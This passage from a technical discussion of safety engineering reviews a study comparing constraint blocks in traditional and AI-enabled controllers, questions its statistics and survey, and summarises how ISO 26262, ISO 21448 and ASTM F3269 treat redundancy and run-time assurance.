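Field reports cover few systems and give little detail about their design. The 2026 study by Yusuf and Gaaloul gives a broader view of how engineers build controllers, but its models come from research, competitions and worked examples, and few are likely to run real machines. Half of the 62 models are traditional, and half use AI. The study examined how many contain constraint blocks, including saturation blocks, which cut off a signal at a maximum or minimum, and rate limiters, which restrict how fast it changes.

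| Type of controller | Models | Models with constraint blocks |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 11 | 8 |
| MPC | 6 | 0 |
| Other traditional | 14 | 2 |
| **All traditional** | **31** | **10 (32.3%)** |
| DRL | 23 | 0 |
| Other neural networks | 3 | 2 |
| Fuzzy logic | 5 | 2 |
| **All AI-enabled** | **31** | **4 (12.9%)** |

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that constraint enforcement is largely absent from AI-enabled models, because designers move it into training through rewards and penalties. An engineer who reviews the finished model then can't trace how the controller stays within its limits.

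The concern is reasonable, but the totals are weak evidence for it. The 23 DRL models share one standard wrapper, so they count as little more than one design. Four of the other eight AI-enabled models have constraint blocks, a higher share than among the traditional models. Even if all 62 designs were independent, a difference as large as that between 32.3% and 12.9% would arise by chance about one time in eight.

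Counting blocks also misses limits that a controller enforces in other ways. None of the six MPC models has a constraint block, but MPC enforces its limits inside the optimiser. The benchmark's DRL cruise controller likewise limits its acceleration inside the network.

Saturation blocks also can't enforce every kind of requirement. In the Guardrails tests, limiting the command was almost enough to control the load factor, which follows the command directly. To enforce an altitude limit, the system had to predict where the aircraft would go.

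### What 13 practitioners saw

Yusuf and Gaaloul also showed screenshots of 12 of the models to 13 people with experience designing controllers. The participants rated how essential each group of blocks was on a scale from 1 to 5. Constraint blocks averaged 2.5 for traditional controllers and 3.1 for AI-enabled ones, although these blocks are rarer in the AI-enabled models.

The clearest sign of a mistake is that participants gave constraint blocks an average of 3.2 for fuel control, the only DRL model in the survey, although no DRL model in the study has such blocks. Yusuf and Gaaloul suggest that the participants mistook blocks that reshape a signal for blocks that limit it. If so, a safety reviewer could make the same mistake and believe that a protection exists when it doesn't.

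Participants may also have rated how important limits ought to be in an AI controller, rather than how important they were in the model shown. The survey is too small to show which explanation is right. The researchers recruited participants through colleagues and professional networks, and screenshots hide details that a reviewer could normally open and inspect.

Only 5 of the 13 participants recognised that the steam condenser's controller was AI-enabled, because conventional blocks surround its neural network. Labelling the learned component would be a simple improvement. Yusuf and Gaaloul go further and propose recording the reward penalties and training conditions in a form that reviewers can inspect. This record would show what the designers intended, but someone would still have to test whether the trained network meets the limits.

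### Redundancy and run-time assurance in the standards

ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It grades safety requirements from A, the least strict, to D. Designers may divide a strict requirement between redundant elements and develop some of them to a lower grade, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. The designers of a car with a neural controller and a separate emergency brake could use this rule if they dealt with shared causes of failure, such as a radar that both systems rely on.

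ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a function's inadequate design or performance, or by foreseeable misuse, rather than by a malfunction. One example is a neural cruise controller that runs exactly as programmed but brakes too late for an unusual lead car. Adding an identical copy of the network would not help, since both would brake too late. Developers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and reduce the risk, for example by restricting when the function may operate.

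ASTM F3269 is the closest of the three to a Simplex architecture. It describes run-time assurance for aircraft with functions too complex to assure by conventional means. Engineers can then concentrate the strictest assurance work on the monitor, the switch and the fallback ("recovery function" in the standard).
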